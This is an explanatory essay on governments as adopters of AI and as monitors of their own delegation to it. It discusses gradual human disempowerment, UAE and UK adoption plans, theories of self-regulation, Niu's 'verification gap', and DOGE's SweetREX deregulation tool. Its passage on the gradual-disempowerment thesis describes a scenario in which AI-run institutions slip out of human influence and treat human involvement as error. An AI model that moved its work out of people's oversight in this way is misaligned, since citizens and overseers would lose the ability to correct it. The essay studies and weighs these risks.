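# Governments as AI adopters and as monitors of delegation to AI

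## What it means for a government to delegate to AI and to monitor delegation

Governments use artificial intelligence (AI) to sort applications, summarise documents, draft letters and, in a growing number of cases, run a procedure from start to finish. They also regulate AI and compile most of the records that anyone could use to learn how public institutions reach decisions. If people were slowly losing influence over those institutions, many citizens would expect their government to notice and warn them, but by then it may have handed much of its own work to AI. To judge whether this double role is a conflict of interest, and whether someone outside government should do the monitoring instead, we first need to define delegation and monitoring.

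Delegation means passing a task or decision from a person to an AI system, whether or not a person still signs the result. For example, a caseworker in a benefits office might once have read a disability application, weighed the medical evidence and written the decision. Now an AI system reads the file and drafts the decision with its reasons, and the caseworker reads the draft and signs it. The office has delegated the drafting, and it may also have delegated the decision, depending on what the caseworker does before signing.

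Human influence is the degree to which people's choices and judgements change what an institution does. Suppose two government offices each issue 1,000 decisions a week from AI drafts. Caseworkers alter 150 of the drafts in the first office and two in the second. Both offices can truthfully say that a human makes every decision. The caseworkers in the second office may have stopped thinking, or their drafts may simply be better. To find out, someone would have to mix faulty drafts in with the real ones and count how many the caseworkers catch, or have experienced staff decide a sample of cases without seeing the drafts. Delegation is fairly easy to count, but measuring influence takes something closer to an experiment. It also means looking beyond caseworkers to the influence of applicants who appeal and voters who want the rules changed.

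The law does little to make the change visible, because the legal description of a decision stays the same when software starts to write what the caseworker signs. In the lecture *Rewiring the State and the Future Civil Service*, Romeo (2026), the head of the British civil service, recalled the Carltona principle, from a 1943 Court of Appeal case, that there is no legal distinction between an official's decision and the minister's. Under that principle, a decision signed by a caseworker is already the minister's in law, even though the minister has never seen the file.

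A monitor is a body that measures how much an institution has delegated and reports the result. It does not need the power to stop anything. A human in the loop is a person who must review an AI system's output before it takes effect. The caseworker does this for one draft at a time, while a monitor would look at all 1,000 drafts and at what the caseworkers did with them. A monitor is independent if its appointment, budget, access to data and right to publish do not depend on the body it watches. A statistics team inside the benefits ministry would be a monitor but not an independent one. An auditor answerable to parliament might be independent, provided the ministry could not withhold the logs.

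### Why states have needed people

One benefits office delegating work to AI hardly threatens anyone's hold on the state, but *Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that a long series of small, individually sensible delegations could strip people of influence over the economy, culture and the state. This could happen without any AI system rebelling or any sudden jump in capability. On this account, institutions are kept serving human interests in two ways. People steer them openly, by voting or by choosing what to buy. Institutions also need human work and thought to function, which keeps them roughly in line with what people want even when nobody is steering. The authors suspect that for states this dependence matters more than elections do. It is also harder to appreciate, because no one has ever seen a state without it.

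States depend on people in several ways. They need taxpayers, most of whom must pay without constant coercion. They also need soldiers and an educated workforce, and Kulveit and colleagues, following the historian Charles Tilly, hold that these needs pushed rulers towards public schooling and wider political rights. Autocracies are only partly exempt, since even a totalitarian regime needs people to staff its police and must fear that they will change sides. Finally, states need officials, who use discretion when they apply laws and can question or refuse an order. In the benefits office, for example, a caseworker may see that a rule produces an absurd result and look for a lawful way round it.

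The paper cites rentier states, which are funded by oil or similar revenue, as evidence that a state becomes less responsive when it depends less on its people. These governments tax their people little and can buy the loyalty of the elites and the army, and their people engage less in politics. The comparison supports only the part of the argument about money. Oil states still employ human officials and soldiers, so their history shows little about the effects of replacing officials with AI.

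Kulveit and colleagues give three reasons a state might replace its human staff with AI. The first is competition, since a country that insists on slower human decisions in defence or economic planning may lose ground to other states. The second is administrative efficiency, since software works at all hours, applies rules consistently and may in time cost less than staff. The third is control, since AI systems, if they work as intended, do not build power bases of their own, take bribes or defy a superior on grounds of conscience. The lack of defiance appeals to rulers but harms everyone else, because a government that no longer needs officials who might refuse orders has removed one of the checks on itself.

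The paper describes a milder and a more extreme version of the consequences. In the milder version, public services improve and crime and petty corruption fall. Elections continue, but politicians turn to AI systems for advice on which laws to pass, how to write them and even what the existing law is. Protest has less influence because the state depends less on citizens' cooperation. Oversight boards remain but have little control over the systems that carry out policy, and reviewing those systems may itself require more AI. In the extreme version, the state pursues its own survival, under laws that people cannot understand, and treats human involvement as a source of error.

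Much of this is forecast. The arguments about taxes and armies assume an economy in which AI does most of the work and a largely automated military, and no country has either. The argument about officials doesn't depend on such changes, because a benefits office can remove its caseworkers' discretion with present technology. That discretion isn't always worth protecting, since a caseworker can be prejudiced or lazy, and a drafting system may treat some applicants more fairly. The paper shows how human influence could decline unnoticed while services improve, which is a reason to measure influence separately from service quality.

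Kulveit and colleagues propose political metrics that include the complexity of legislation, as a rough guide to whether people can still understand it; the role of AI systems in legal processes, policy-making and the security services; and how far traditional democratic mechanisms still affect outcomes. They concede that the work is hard, since there is often no outside reference point for judging how well an institution serves people, and they leave open how to tell AI that helps an official from AI that displaces one. They also don't name a body to collect the figures, which matters because only the government holds some of the data. Anyone can measure the length of a statute from the published text, but only the benefits ministry, or someone it lets in, can count the drafts its caseworkers changed. They also warn, in a different context, that relying on the state to repair losses of influence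 elsewhere may only shift the burden onto the state.

### Governments in both roles

The US federal government has used AI since 2025 to review regulations and to work with fewer staff. Other governments have set goals that are at least as ambitious, and the United Arab Emirates has announced the most far-reaching. The Dubai Media Office's *Mohammed bin Rashid unveils framework to deploy agentic AI*, the official announcement of April 2026, says the UAE's federal government intends to move half of its sectors, services and operations to agentic AI within two years. Agentic AI systems carry out a series of actions by themselves. The announcement includes "autonomous execution and decision-making", which in the benefits office example would remove the caseworker's signature too.

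Over the two years, the government will assess ministers, directors general and whole entities on their ability to adopt the new systems and on how quickly they do so. A taskforce under the minister of cabinet affairs leads the work and tracks its progress. *Mohammed bin Rashid reviews progress of project to deploy Agentic AI* (Dubai Protocol, 2026) reports that Sheikh Mohammed bin Rashid, the prime minister who announced the project, was already reviewing its progress on 12 May. The plan promises continuous assessment of performance and impact, but the announcement assigns none of this work to anyone outside the government and includes no rule for counting the half. The AI itself is also expected to evaluate results in real time.

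Britain's programme has no such headline number. Ministers published a digital roadmap in January 2026, according to Civil Service World's *Six months on, how is the digital roadmap progressing?* (2026). The UK government's *Harness the power of AI for the public good* commits departments to "responsible AI adoption" but admits that careless design could create new barriers for people who are already disadvantaged. In May, a Civil Service (2026) blog post told staff that every department was preparing a plan to increase its use of AI, and that some teams already used it to process casework faster. The Cabinet Office's *Cabinet Secretary's Objectives 2026-27* (2026), which the prime minister agrees, gained new objectives on 5 November. One is to lead the adoption of AI in the civil service, as Hill (2026) noted in *Eight ways the Cabinet Secretary could fix Whitehall*. A few days later Romeo,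 the Cabinet Secretary, proposed small "Frontier Teams" that would be free to redesign services from scratch. In *What the Cabinet Secretary's new Frontier Teams will need*, Loosemore (2026) welcomed the idea, mentioned a new £50 million AI fund in the Budget, and pointed out that Romeo had made guardrails the overriding principle.

On 30 November the same government presented itself as a guardian. In the Prime Minister's Office's *We need to draw a line in the sand* (2026), Andy Burnham urged nations to agree that humans must always keep control of AI, whose future "must be shaped by elected governments serving the public". Burnham wants international agreement on four guardrails:

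- AI does what people want, and people can tell when it goes wrong and step in.
- Developers are open about risks and quick to report incidents, so that governments and the public know of them.
- Independent experts can check that developers are managing the risks.
- The public can be confident that AI serves good ends and stays out of the hands of bad actors.

The independent checks apply to the companies that build AI. The four points do not require departments to disclose how much of their own work they have passed to AI or how often their officials overrule its drafts. Burnham had in mind the danger of AI that improves itself without human direction, which is a different problem from a benefits office that stops reading its drafts. But the same statement contains a parallel on cyber security. A bill will set tougher rules for health, energy and water services, while ministers offer an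 amendment that commits them to review whether the rules should apply to government services. They made the offer shortly after an attack on the Department for Work and Pensions, which pays Britain's benefits.

The two roles are also based in the same office. In July 2026 the government created an AI Taskforce, chaired by the science minister, Patrick Vallance (Civil Service World, *Patrick Vallance to chair AI Taskforce*, 2026). According to the UK government's *AI to power change at the heart of government*, the Taskforce will lead AI adoption across the public sector from the Office for the Prime Minister and the Cabinet, which will also take over responsibility for the AI Security Institute, the state's own tester of advanced models. Burnham's new Cabinet committee is likewise meant to unlock AI's opportunities while managing it safely. *Cabinet Office offers up to £163k for AI innovation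 director* (Dunton, 2026) reports a vacancy for an official responsible for "championing, coordinating and tracking" AI adoption across departments. Because that official must champion adoption, they will have more reason to track launches and hours saved than how rarely caseworkers change a draft.

Australia has separated adoption from oversight a little. Under guidance from the Australian Department of Finance (2025), each agency has an accountable official, who answers for AI policy and high-risk uses, and a chief AI officer, who drives adoption. The *People* chapter of the Australian Government's public-service AI plan describes the chief AI officer's role as accelerating adoption and changing the culture. The split gives someone in the agency a reason to raise doubts, but it falls well short of independence because both officials work inside the agency whose systems are in question.

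### The argument in five premises

The case for an independent monitor can be set out as a chain:

1. The state delegates much of its work to AI, and increasingly so.
2. The executive that delegates is also the body that would measure any loss of human influence.
3. That executive gains from delegating and pays for bad findings.
4. This distorts what it measures and reports.
5. An independent monitor would do better.

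Each step in this argument can fail independently. Plans and targets like those of the Emirates and Britain show what governments intend, but a government can announce many uses of AI while its offices work much as before. Courts, auditors, legislatures and journalists may already do enough of the measuring that the executive has no monopoly on it. Political incentives are also mixed. The Emirati minister whose appraisal depends on speed has reason to dislike a finding that officials no longer read what they sign, but a minister may also prefer a small embarrassment now to a scandal later, and a new government can benefit from exposing what its predecessor delegated.

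A strong incentive to distort reports does not prove that officials distort them. Professional pride, publication rules and the fear of discovery keep many officials honest about figures that hurt them. When officials do distort a report, they don't need a false number. The benefits office can report average processing times and leave out how many drafts its caseworkers changed, or it can list the drafting system as a writing aid. An outside monitor that lacks data, technical staff or a secure budget could easily do worse than a ministry that reports on itself under strict rules.

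### Conflict of interest, corruption and incapacity

A conflict of interest is a situation that can exist without anyone doing wrong. If the head of the benefits office earns promotion by expanding the use of AI and also reports how often staff overrule it, they have a conflict of interest even if every figure is correct. Corruption requires an act, such as taking money from the software's vendor to hide bad results. Incapacity means that officials cannot get the information even if they want it. For example, if the software saves only the signed letter and discards the draft, nobody can work out what the caseworker changed.

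Corruption, incapacity and conflict of interest can all look the same from outside, because each can leave a number missing. The direction of the errors helps to tell them apart. An office that only lacks skill or records should overstate its use of AI about as often as it understates it, and should improve once it gets money and trained staff. Errors that mostly make the office look good, and that persist after it gets the money, suggest that its interests are causing them. The remedies also differ: prosecutors for corruption, engineers and budgets for incapacity, and a separation of roles for conflict of interest.

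Conflict and incapacity are the hardest pair to tell apart in practice, because the executive decides what its own software records. An office may have no log of changed drafts because nobody thought to keep one, or because a manager saw no benefit in paying for one. Knowing whether anyone asked for the log, and who refused, helps to tell which. Some incapacity would remain under any arrangement. An independent monitor would have the same difficulty as a ministry with the unsolved problem Kulveit and colleagues raise, which is how to tell help from displacement.

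## Theoretical arguments for and against letting governments monitor themselves

### One agency correcting another

Political scientists asked whether a state can police its own offices long before any office used AI. In *Can the Government Regulate Itself?*, Wilson and Rachal (1977) argued that governments find it harder to regulate public bodies than private ones. Some policies work only if one agency can get another to change its behaviour, and they argued that this remains a problem even when every agency is efficient and responsive.

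Suppose a digital ministry wants the benefits ministry to log every AI draft that its caseworkers change. *Differentiating Regulation of Public and Private Institutions* (Koppell, 1998) sorts Wilson and Rachal's reasons for pessimism about government regulating itself into four obstacles, and the digital ministry could face all four.

A regulator overseeing another government agency has no funds to cut off. The federal government can threaten to stop a private hospital's payments from Medicare and Medicaid, the public health insurance programmes. But Congress funds the Veterans Administration's hospitals separately, so no other agency can make that threat against them. The Tennessee Valley Authority (TVA), a federal power company, is funded by its own earnings and bonds and has strongly resisted interference.

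The benefits ministry also has competing goals. The TVA had a worse environmental record than most private utilities, but its mission was to supply cheap power to poor Americans. The Boston Housing Authority, which had an abysmal record of complying with the housing code, pointed to its duty to keep rents low. Similarly, the benefits ministry could say that having to log drafts delays payments to disabled people. Such conflicts multiply as governments ask more of a public body. Wilson and Richardson observed in *Public Ownership vs. Energy Conservation* (1985) that the traditional case for public power companies was lower prices, but this later became only one of several demands on utilities.

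The digital ministry also has no means of control. Wilson and Rachal's example is a federal office that tried to improve other agencies' employment practices and their use of minority contractors. The office did not control those agencies' budgets, staff or structure, whereas the government could have ended a private company's contract or taken the company to court. Finally, agencies are independent of one another. The benefits minister can look for allies elsewhere in government, and Wilson and Rachal believed that the separation of powers stops courts from settling a dispute between two agencies.

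A monitor avoids part of this difficulty because it doesn't have to change the benefits ministry's decisions. But it does need the log, and if the ministry refuses to share it, the monitor faces the same obstacles. So does an independent monitor, since an outside auditor has no more control over the ministry's funds and staff than the digital ministry has. Wilson and Rachal's argument therefore gives little reason to prefer an outside monitor to an inside one, unless a law gives the outside monitor a right to the data.

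Koppell mainly objected that all the regulated bodies in Wilson and Rachal's examples are public. Private companies may be just as hard to regulate, in which case the examples show only that regulation is hard. He also doubted the contrast between regulating public and private bodies. Withholding money from a hospital is so blunt and self-defeating that a health department is unlikely to do it. Regulators of private industry also face competing goals. The Federal Aviation Administration, for example, has struggled to balance safety rules against promoting the airlines.

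Koppell compared 16 existing case studies, eight of public bodies and eight of private companies or industries, to find out whether regulation differs between the two groups. He coded each case for the regulator's structure, the aim of the rules, the means of enforcement, the tone of the relationship and the role of the courts. The two groups were mostly alike, and regulators relied on penalties in six of the eight cases in each. Relations were cooperative in four public cases and two private ones. Courts were active in four public cases and two private ones, which contradicts Wilson and Rachal's view that judicial remedies don't reach public bodies.

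The difference in tone is hard to interpret. In comparisons between countries, cooperation is associated with more effective regulation, but it can also be a sign that the regulated body has captured its regulator. The difference also depends heavily on two of the four cooperative public bodies, the mortgage companies Fannie Mae and Freddie Mac, which had private shareholders and shared a regulator. Without them, the gap nearly disappears, with two of six public cases cooperative against two of eight private ones. The gap in court activity widens, to four of six public cases against two of eight private ones. Koppell coded the cases himself, stressed how few they were, and did not try to measure whether regulation worked. His pilot weakens the claim about courts but does not settle whether Wilson and Rachal's conclusion is right.

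Koppell suggests that courts are busier in public cases because people can more easily bring rights claims against the state. But people must first know that they have a claim, and an applicant whose refusal letter began as an AI draft may not know. In *From Government to Regulatory Governance*, the economists Bortolotti and Perotti share some of Wilson and Rachal's pessimism, arguing that it may be harder for citizens to restrain political abuse than for governments to regulate private activity. They add, however, that weak institutions make regulators easy to capture. The political scientists David Konisky and Manuel Teodoro later supplied the missing comparison of public and private bodies, with a formal model and a statistical test.

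### The private cost of disclosure

Wilson and Rachal explain how an agency can resist a monitor. A modest cost can be enough to give it an incentive to do so. All the figures in the following calculation are invented.

A benefits office must decide whether to list its drafting tool in a public register. There is a 10% chance that the tool has a serious fault, which would cost $2 million in wrongly refused benefits and repairs if nobody noticed it for a year. The office would bear only $100,000 of this, and claimants would bear the rest. Listing the tool would allow outsiders to find the fault early and prevent the loss. Preparing the entry would take $5,000 of staff time, and listing would also carry a 30% chance of a hostile news story, which would cost the office $40,000 in management time and lost goodwill.

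| Effect of listing the tool | For the office | For everyone, including the office |
|---|---|---|
| Preparing the entry | −$5,000 | −$5,000 |
| Expected cost of a hostile story | −$12,000 | −$12,000 |
| Expected gain from finding a fault early | +$10,000 | +$200,000 |
| Total | −$7,000 | +$183,000 |

The office leaves the tool off the register, although listing it would leave people $183,000 better off overall. The office would gain $5,000 from listing the tool if there were no risk of a hostile story, but the expected embarrassment from such a story, valued at $12,000, outweighs that gain.

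Such omissions would be more likely for tools that attract press attention. Suppose the office has a second tool, which sorts mail. It carries the same risk of a fault but has only one chance in ten of attracting a hostile story, because few reporters care about mail. The expected embarrassment falls to $4,000, and the office gains $1,000 by listing the tool. The register would then include the mail sorter but omit the software that drafts decisions.

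A penalty for hiding tools could lead the office to disclose them if someone is likely to find them. If outsiders discover one hidden tool in ten, the penalty must exceed $70,000 to outweigh the $7,000 that the office saves by staying silent. If a monitor with access to the office's software contracts finds half of the hidden tools, any penalty above $14,000 is enough. The monitor doesn't need the power to punish the office, as long as a legislature or the press would do so after a discovery.

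If the office instead bore $200,000 of the loss from a fault, its expected gain would double to $20,000 and it would list the tool without outside pressure. Whether an agency lists its tools voluntarily therefore depends largely on how much of the harm from its bad automation it bears itself. That share may be small for benefits agencies, because claimants can't switch to another provider.

### Failures that nobody sees

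An office can disclose only what it knows, and *The Chancellor Trap* (Niu, 2026) uses Chinese history to describe how a government can lose sight of its own failures. In 1380 the first Ming emperor abolished the post of prime minister to keep executive power for himself. Nobody could read all the paperwork, so secretaries began to attach a proposed reply to each document. Only the emperor could approve the reply, but rejecting it meant working through the problem again from scratch, so in practice the draft became the decision. Under the earlier Tang dynasty, court eunuchs who had started as messengers gained similar influence by choosing which reports reached the emperor first.

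Niu sees the same arrangement in an office where software retrieves documents, a language model writes a draft and an official approves it. To check the draft properly, the official must return to the sources and repeat the work the software was supposed to save. Under time pressure, the sensible choice is to approve the draft without a proper check. Niu uses the term "verification gap" for the resulting distance between the official's formal authority and their ability to check the draft.

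Niu also argues that a smooth digital administration can handle complaints and errors internally, so fewer of them reach a newspaper or a parliament, even if the office makes as many errors as before. Niu calls the point at which a failure becomes publicly visible the legibility threshold. Legislatures often rely on outside complaints to learn that something is wrong, because constant inspection is expensive, and they stop looking if the complaints stop. An administration that fixes its faults and one that hides them would then both have a clean public record.

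Niu looked for signs of this in ten advanced democracies between 2016 and 2024, comparing the United Nations' index of online public services, which runs from 0 to 1, with the AI Incident Database, which collects AI failures from news and other public reports. When a country's index was 0.1 higher, the chance that the database contained any incident from the following year tended to be about ten percentage points lower. The coefficient was −1.004 with a standard error of 0.498, just short of statistical significance at the usual 5 per cent level. A different model reached that level, but it used only six countries because it excludes those that had incidents every year or never. The index had no clear relation to the number of incidents per head. Niu takes these results together as a sign that digital administration makes failures less visible without making them rarer.

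The data give that reading little support. The database includes failures of private AI products, and it isn't obvious how better online public services would hide a fault in a company's chatbot. The index measures how many services a state offers online, which is weak evidence of whether officials rely on AI drafts. The model of incidents per head also covers all 80 country-years, including those without an incident, so it can't isolate what happens once a failure has become public. Niu presents the exercise as a plausibility check and accepts that it can't rule out the rival explanation that capable states are simply safer. Niu counters that explanation with the welfare scandals in Australia and the Netherlands, two highly digital administrations in which harm accumulated for a long time before it became widely visible.

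The mechanism is more convincing than the statistics, and it would operate even without a conflict of interest. A minister who wanted to report honestly would see as few signs of trouble in the record as everyone else, and so would an independent monitor who read only the finished files. Niu therefore proposes that software record which documents it found but left out, that officials inspect evidence before approving high-stakes drafts, and that each of these drafts come with a written counter-argument. Niu also wants the people who judge safety to be independent of those who improve the system's measured performance. An agency could arrange that separation internally, so Niu's argument supports a separate team more clearly than an outside body.

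### Shifting the burden onto the state

Kulveit and colleagues also worry that when people turn to the state to make up for losses elsewhere, the state can gain economic leverage over them. Suppose AI takes over most paid work, and the state taxes the profits and pays everyone an income. People keep their standard of living, but they now depend on the state's payments, and the state no longer needs their taxes.

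The same can happen with culture. A state could protect people from harmful AI-made media by deciding what may circulate, but this would give it more power over how citizens understand the world, including their own government. Giving voters more control over the state wouldn't fully solve this, because any changes AI had made to the culture would then affect the state more. In each case, one institution takes on some of another's burden, and its own failure would then do more harm.

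The argument shows that the burden moves, but not that people end up with less influence overall. Pensioners depend on state payments, yet in many democracies they are among the voters politicians are least willing to offend. Dependence on the state is most dangerous when votes, lawsuits and protests have also stopped influencing the government. Still, errors in what the state reports about itself matter more when people depend on it more. A monitor that only publishes figures adds far less to the state's power than a ministry that pays everyone's income. But if everyone trusts a single monitor, part of the burden has moved again, which is a reason to let several bodies examine the same data.

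Others worry more about governments becoming too powerful than about governments failing. *Misalignment by design* (2026), from the Competitive Enterprise Institute, a free-market think tank in Washington, argues that the greatest danger may be a government that uses AI to gain power. AI makes it easier to collect information, classify people and predict what they will do, so officials can apply their judgement, including their mistakes, to millions of people at once. The institute is especially suspicious when governments cite safety or privacy as grounds for controlling AI infrastructure, and it opposes creating any general apparatus for regulating AI.

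That suspicion is a reason to limit the state's powers over private AI. It is a much weaker reason to oppose a body that publishes how the state uses AI, since such a body would restrain the power the institute fears. The institute itself complains that the debate ignores the federal government's own use of AI.

Bullock, Hammond and Krier (2025), in *AGI, Governments, and Free Societies*, draw on the economists Daron Acemoglu and James Robinson's idea that a free society exists in a narrow corridor between a state that dominates it and a state too weak to govern. They argue that artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that matches or exceeds people at all decision-making tasks, could push a society out on either side. It could give the state unprecedented means of surveillance, or strengthen companies and other groups until the state lost its authority. A government that kept AI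 out of its offices to protect human discretion might therefore become unable to govern. A monitor that counted only lost human influence would miss that risk, so it would also have to report the harm from refusing a tool, such as longer waits for disability decisions.

### When judging one's own case is worth the cost

One argument against letting governments monitor themselves is the old legal maxim that nobody should be judge in their own cause. Vermeule (2012), in *Contra Nemo Iudex in Sua Causa*, calls the maxim a misleading half-truth. Members of the US Congress set their own salaries, federal judges decide lawsuits about judges' pay, and many agencies write rules, prosecute people under them and then decide the cases. Vermeule argues that critics of such arrangements must always show not only that there is a conflict of interest, but also that someone could avoid it and that avoiding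 it would do more good than harm.

Self-monitoring is sometimes unavoidable, because someone must have the final say, and whoever has it judges the limits of their own power. For example, if courts review what the legislature does, they also decide the limits of their own authority. Impartial bodies may also be possible in theory but unlikely to survive in politics, because politicians create them and choose their members. Vermeule cites evidence that US presidents typically control policy at "independent" agencies by the end of their first term, partly through appointments. In 2011, Arizona's governor and state senate dismissed the chair of an independent commission that drew electoral districts, although the state's supreme court soon reinstated her.

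In other cases an impartial judge is available, but using one has too many drawbacks. It may be too expensive, so local tennis tournaments often provide referees only for the last rounds and have players call their own lines in earlier ones. An impartial judge may also know less about the case, which is partly why a federal judge rules first on a request to step aside. In *Withrow v. Larkin* (1975), the Supreme Court allowed a medical board to investigate doctors and then decide the charges, because a ban on combining those functions would have disrupted too many procedures that worked well.

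An outside judge can also threaten a body's independence. At the Philadelphia Convention of 1787, delegates worried that members of Congress would overpay themselves, but also about letting the states pay them. Alexander Hamilton warned that "those who pay are the masters of those who are paid". A monitor that answered to the legislature could similarly use its reports to steer a ministry's policy. Finally, an outside judge may lack what Vermeule calls energy. Having a stake in an outcome gives people a reason to act, and an impartial outsider without one may do very little.

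All four drawbacks apply to monitoring, but they are a better reason to let a ministry decide its own cases than to let it be the only body that reports on them. Only one body can make the final decision on a disability claim, but any number can publish figures on how the ministry handles claims, so the argument that self-judgement is unavoidable is much weaker for monitoring. The ministry also keeps its expertise and authority when an outsider counts how many drafts its caseworkers changed. Giving outsiders access to case files still costs money and puts claimants' privacy at risk, and officials who expect a hostile report may write less down.

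Vermeule advises asking how much one more safeguard adds to existing ones, settling for some impartiality rather than the maximum, and looking for substitutes. The Convention let each chamber of Congress expel its own members but required a two-thirds vote, which made abuse harder without bringing in an outsider. A comparable rule for AI would leave the benefits ministry in charge of its figures but require its software to log every draft and change automatically.

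The tennis example suggests dividing the monitoring by what is at stake. The ministry could report on its own mail sorting while outsiders checked disability decisions. Players who call their own lines have a reason to be fair while they still need fairness from their opponents, but Vermeule expects more self-serving calls near the end of the match. By the same logic, a ministry's reports about itself may be least reliable shortly before an election or during a scandal, when people most need them.

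### Learning to oversee AI by using it

A more direct defence of the government's double role is that officials can't oversee a technology they don't use. Vaintrob (2025) argued in *The AI Adoption Gap*, published by the research organisation Forethought, that the US federal government was adopting AI too slowly. Private-sector job listings were four times as likely as public ones to relate to AI, and the Department of Defense accounted for 70 to 90 per cent of federal AI contracts, leaving civilian agencies far behind.

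On this view, slow adoption damages oversight in two ways. An agency without experienced staff can't test a product or compare suppliers, so it becomes more dependent on the companies it should be supervising. Delay also makes a later rush more likely, because pressure to automate keeps growing. After a crisis or a change of political priorities, an agency may introduce powerful systems with little time for testing. Gradual adoption gives officials time to learn while mistakes still do little harm.

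Since Vaintrob wrote in April 2025, governments such as the Emirates have set out to adopt AI much faster. In those cases, Vaintrob's warnings about haste now matter more than the concern about slow adoption. Vaintrob lists several dangers of adoption, including that growing reliance on AI could weaken the government's oversight of AI companies, and that people who control government systems could shape what those systems do.

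The need for experience is a good reason for officials to use AI, but not for the same officials to report on the results. An auditor can learn how a drafting tool behaves by running a copy of it on old cases, without being responsible for how many tools the ministry launches. Vaintrob similarly suggests that governments explore how to separate the incentives of officials who buy AI from those of officials who regulate it, and proposes third-party auditors as a backstop in case the federal government becomes too weak to do the job. But technical staff are scarce. If a government can barely hire one competent team, splitting it into a team that builds and a team that checks could leave both too weak. Whether to separate the roles therefore depends partly on how many skilled people a state can attract, and on whether its monitor can borrow them from universities or other countries.

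### A state that is already divided

A democratic state already contains many bodies with reasons to embarrass one another. Opposition parties want to win office, legislators question ministers, and courts hear complaints from citizens. James Madison, a main drafter of the US Constitution, expected legislators to be biased and relied on rival institutions, each with its own ambitions, to restrain one another. Rivals have a motive to monitor one another that a neutral monitor may lack, and if their rivalry works, a new monitoring body would add little.

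Vermeule doubts that Madison's scheme works reliably. Nothing in it ensures that officials defend their institution rather than their party. A legislature whose majority supports the president may therefore prefer not to know how often caseworkers overrule their software. When different parties control the legislature and the executive, the legislature may investigate eagerly and exaggerate what it finds. In either case, the amount of monitoring depends more on the last election than on how much the state has delegated to AI.

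Rivals also need information about failures. Judges depend on lawsuits and voters on news stories, and neither will appear if a failure stays inside the administration, as Niu fears. Georgetown Law's *Legitimacy and Accountability in the Information-Era Administrative State* (2026) argues that a rapid influx of automated "solutions" has made matters worse in a US administrative system already struggling with technical opacity and unequal access. If so, the existing checks are losing information just as they have more to check. A monitor without powers would suit this situation well, because it would give courts, legislators and journalists information they can't collect themselves and let them decide what to do with it.

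Governments can still fail to act on what a monitor finds. Bullock and colleagues mention a field evaluation of government software that identified fraudulent firms. Inspectors confirmed that the firms didn't exist, but the tax department followed up late and inconsistently because it had no clear process for acting on the warnings. If a monitor found that caseworkers sign drafts without reading them, the follow-up could be just as poor unless someone, such as the responsible minister, were required to answer its report by a fixed date.

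## US federal documents on AI in regulatory review and staff cuts, 2025–2026

In early 2025 the Trump administration set up the Department of Government Efficiency (DOGE), a cost-cutting initiative led by Elon Musk that wound down after less than a year. DOGE pressed federal agencies to cut staff and to use AI for work that lawyers, analysts and contracting officers had done. Some of its instructions and code have since become public, so outsiders can see in unusual detail how the government intended to divide work between people and software.

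The fullest set of documents concerns SweetREX, a tool for repealing regulations, which DOGE offered to the Department of Housing and Urban Development (HUD) in summer 2025. Democracy Forward, a legal advocacy group, obtained them under the Freedom of Information Act. The Lever, an investigative news outlet, reported on them first, in an article that Jacobin also published as *Trump Officials Built an AI Tool to Turbocharge Deregulation* (2026). FedScoop's *DOGE pitched AI-fueled ‘regulation extermination’ tool to HUD* followed in May 2026. The released file, *SweetREX Deregulation AI Decision Tool*, contains the guide DOGE gave reviewers and several versions of its sales presentation.

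### How SweetREX worked

American agencies write regulations under powers that Congress grants them. To repeal a regulation, an agency usually publishes a proposal, takes public comments and issues a final rule that responds to them. DOGE's slides divide this procedure into steps and assign the slow part of each step to software.

SweetREX first collected the text of every section of HUD's rules and the statutes each section cites as its authority. It then passed both to a large language model, along with more than 8,000 words of instructions. The model was mainly Google's Gemini, according to Notice & Comment's *FAR from the APA*, a 2026 legal commentary by James Goodwin and Arvind Salem. For each section, the model returned a YES or NO on whether a statute requires that section, a recommendation to keep, delete or partly delete it, and a rationale.

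DOGE gave the model nine criteria drawn from Executive Order 14219, President Trump's deregulation order, and *Loper Bright Enterprises v. Raimondo*, the 2024 case in which the Supreme Court told judges to stop deferring to agencies' readings of ambiguous statutes. Four of the criteria concern legal authority, such as whether a rule goes beyond the best reading of its statute. One covers rules that merely repeat the statute, and another covers rules that classify people by race. The remaining three concern policy: whether a rule's costs to private parties appear to outweigh its public benefits, whether it impedes innovation or economic development, and whether it burdens businesses unduly.

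The model's inputs were poorly suited to applying the policy criteria. DOGE's slide on those inputs lists only legal texts, with no data on what a rule costs or what it has achieved. To weigh costs against benefits, the model would have had to rely on the wording of the rule and what it had learned in training.

The YES or NO question also favours deletion. Congress often lets an agency decide how to run a programme, so many lawful rules are not required by any statute. DOGE's slides use HUD's ethics rules as a sample, including limits on employees' financial interests in housing that HUD subsidises. HUD may have the authority to impose those limits even if Congress did not require those exact ones.

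HUD staff received the model's output as a spreadsheet with one row per section. In each row, a reviewer chose AGREE, DISAGREE or EXCLUDE. EXCLUDE was for sections that HUD couldn't sensibly repeal this way, such as those it was already changing in a separate proceeding. For sections that would stay, reviewers then considered which clauses to cut. They also recommended a legal procedure: an ordinary proposal for controversial changes, a "direct final rule" for routine ones, or, for urgent ones, an "interim final rule", which takes effect immediately, with public comment afterwards.

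The lawyers then uploaded the spreadsheet. The software produced a marked-up copy of the regulation and drafts of both a proposal and a direct final rule, since drafting both took hardly any extra effort. The lawyers would edit the drafts and send them to the Office of Information and Regulatory Affairs (OIRA), the White House office that reviews federal rules. Once the public had commented, the software would group comments that made similar arguments and summarise them. The lawyers would select the arguments they wanted in the final rule and receive a draft by email within minutes.

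The comment stage gives people outside government a direct way to influence a rule. Agencies had used software to categorise comments for years before SweetREX, but with SweetREX, officials would work mainly from the software's summary of the arguments. A tenant who described an unusual problem might therefore affect the outcome only if the problem still appeared in the summary after the software grouped the comments.

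DOGE probably wrote the guide for several departments, since its worked examples come from farm regulations. In one example, the passages apparently marked for deletion include a penalty for processors who knowingly sell more sugar than their allocation.

### Elimination as the default

DOGE told HUD's staff that "the proposed regulatory eliminations are the default case". A reviewer who agreed with a deletion proposed by the model only had to select one word. A reviewer who wanted to keep the section had to write three or four sentences, ideally explaining why it was essential to HUD's mission, its legal duties or the integrity of a programme. Deleting a section that the model had recommended keeping took about one sentence.

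Some invented figures show how much the burden of explanation can matter. Suppose the model recommends deleting 500 sections, and one reviewer has 40 hours to check them. Reading each section and the model's rationale takes three minutes, or 25 hours in all. If a convincing defence of a section takes 20 minutes to write, the reviewer can save 45 sections in the remaining 15 hours. The other 455 are deleted, even if the reviewer thinks that 150 of the 500 should stay.

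If the reviewer must instead spend 20 minutes justifying each deletion, the same person with the same opinions can delete only 45 sections in the week. Real reviewers could narrow the gap by asking for more time or reusing a paragraph, but the default would still favour deletion whenever time was short.

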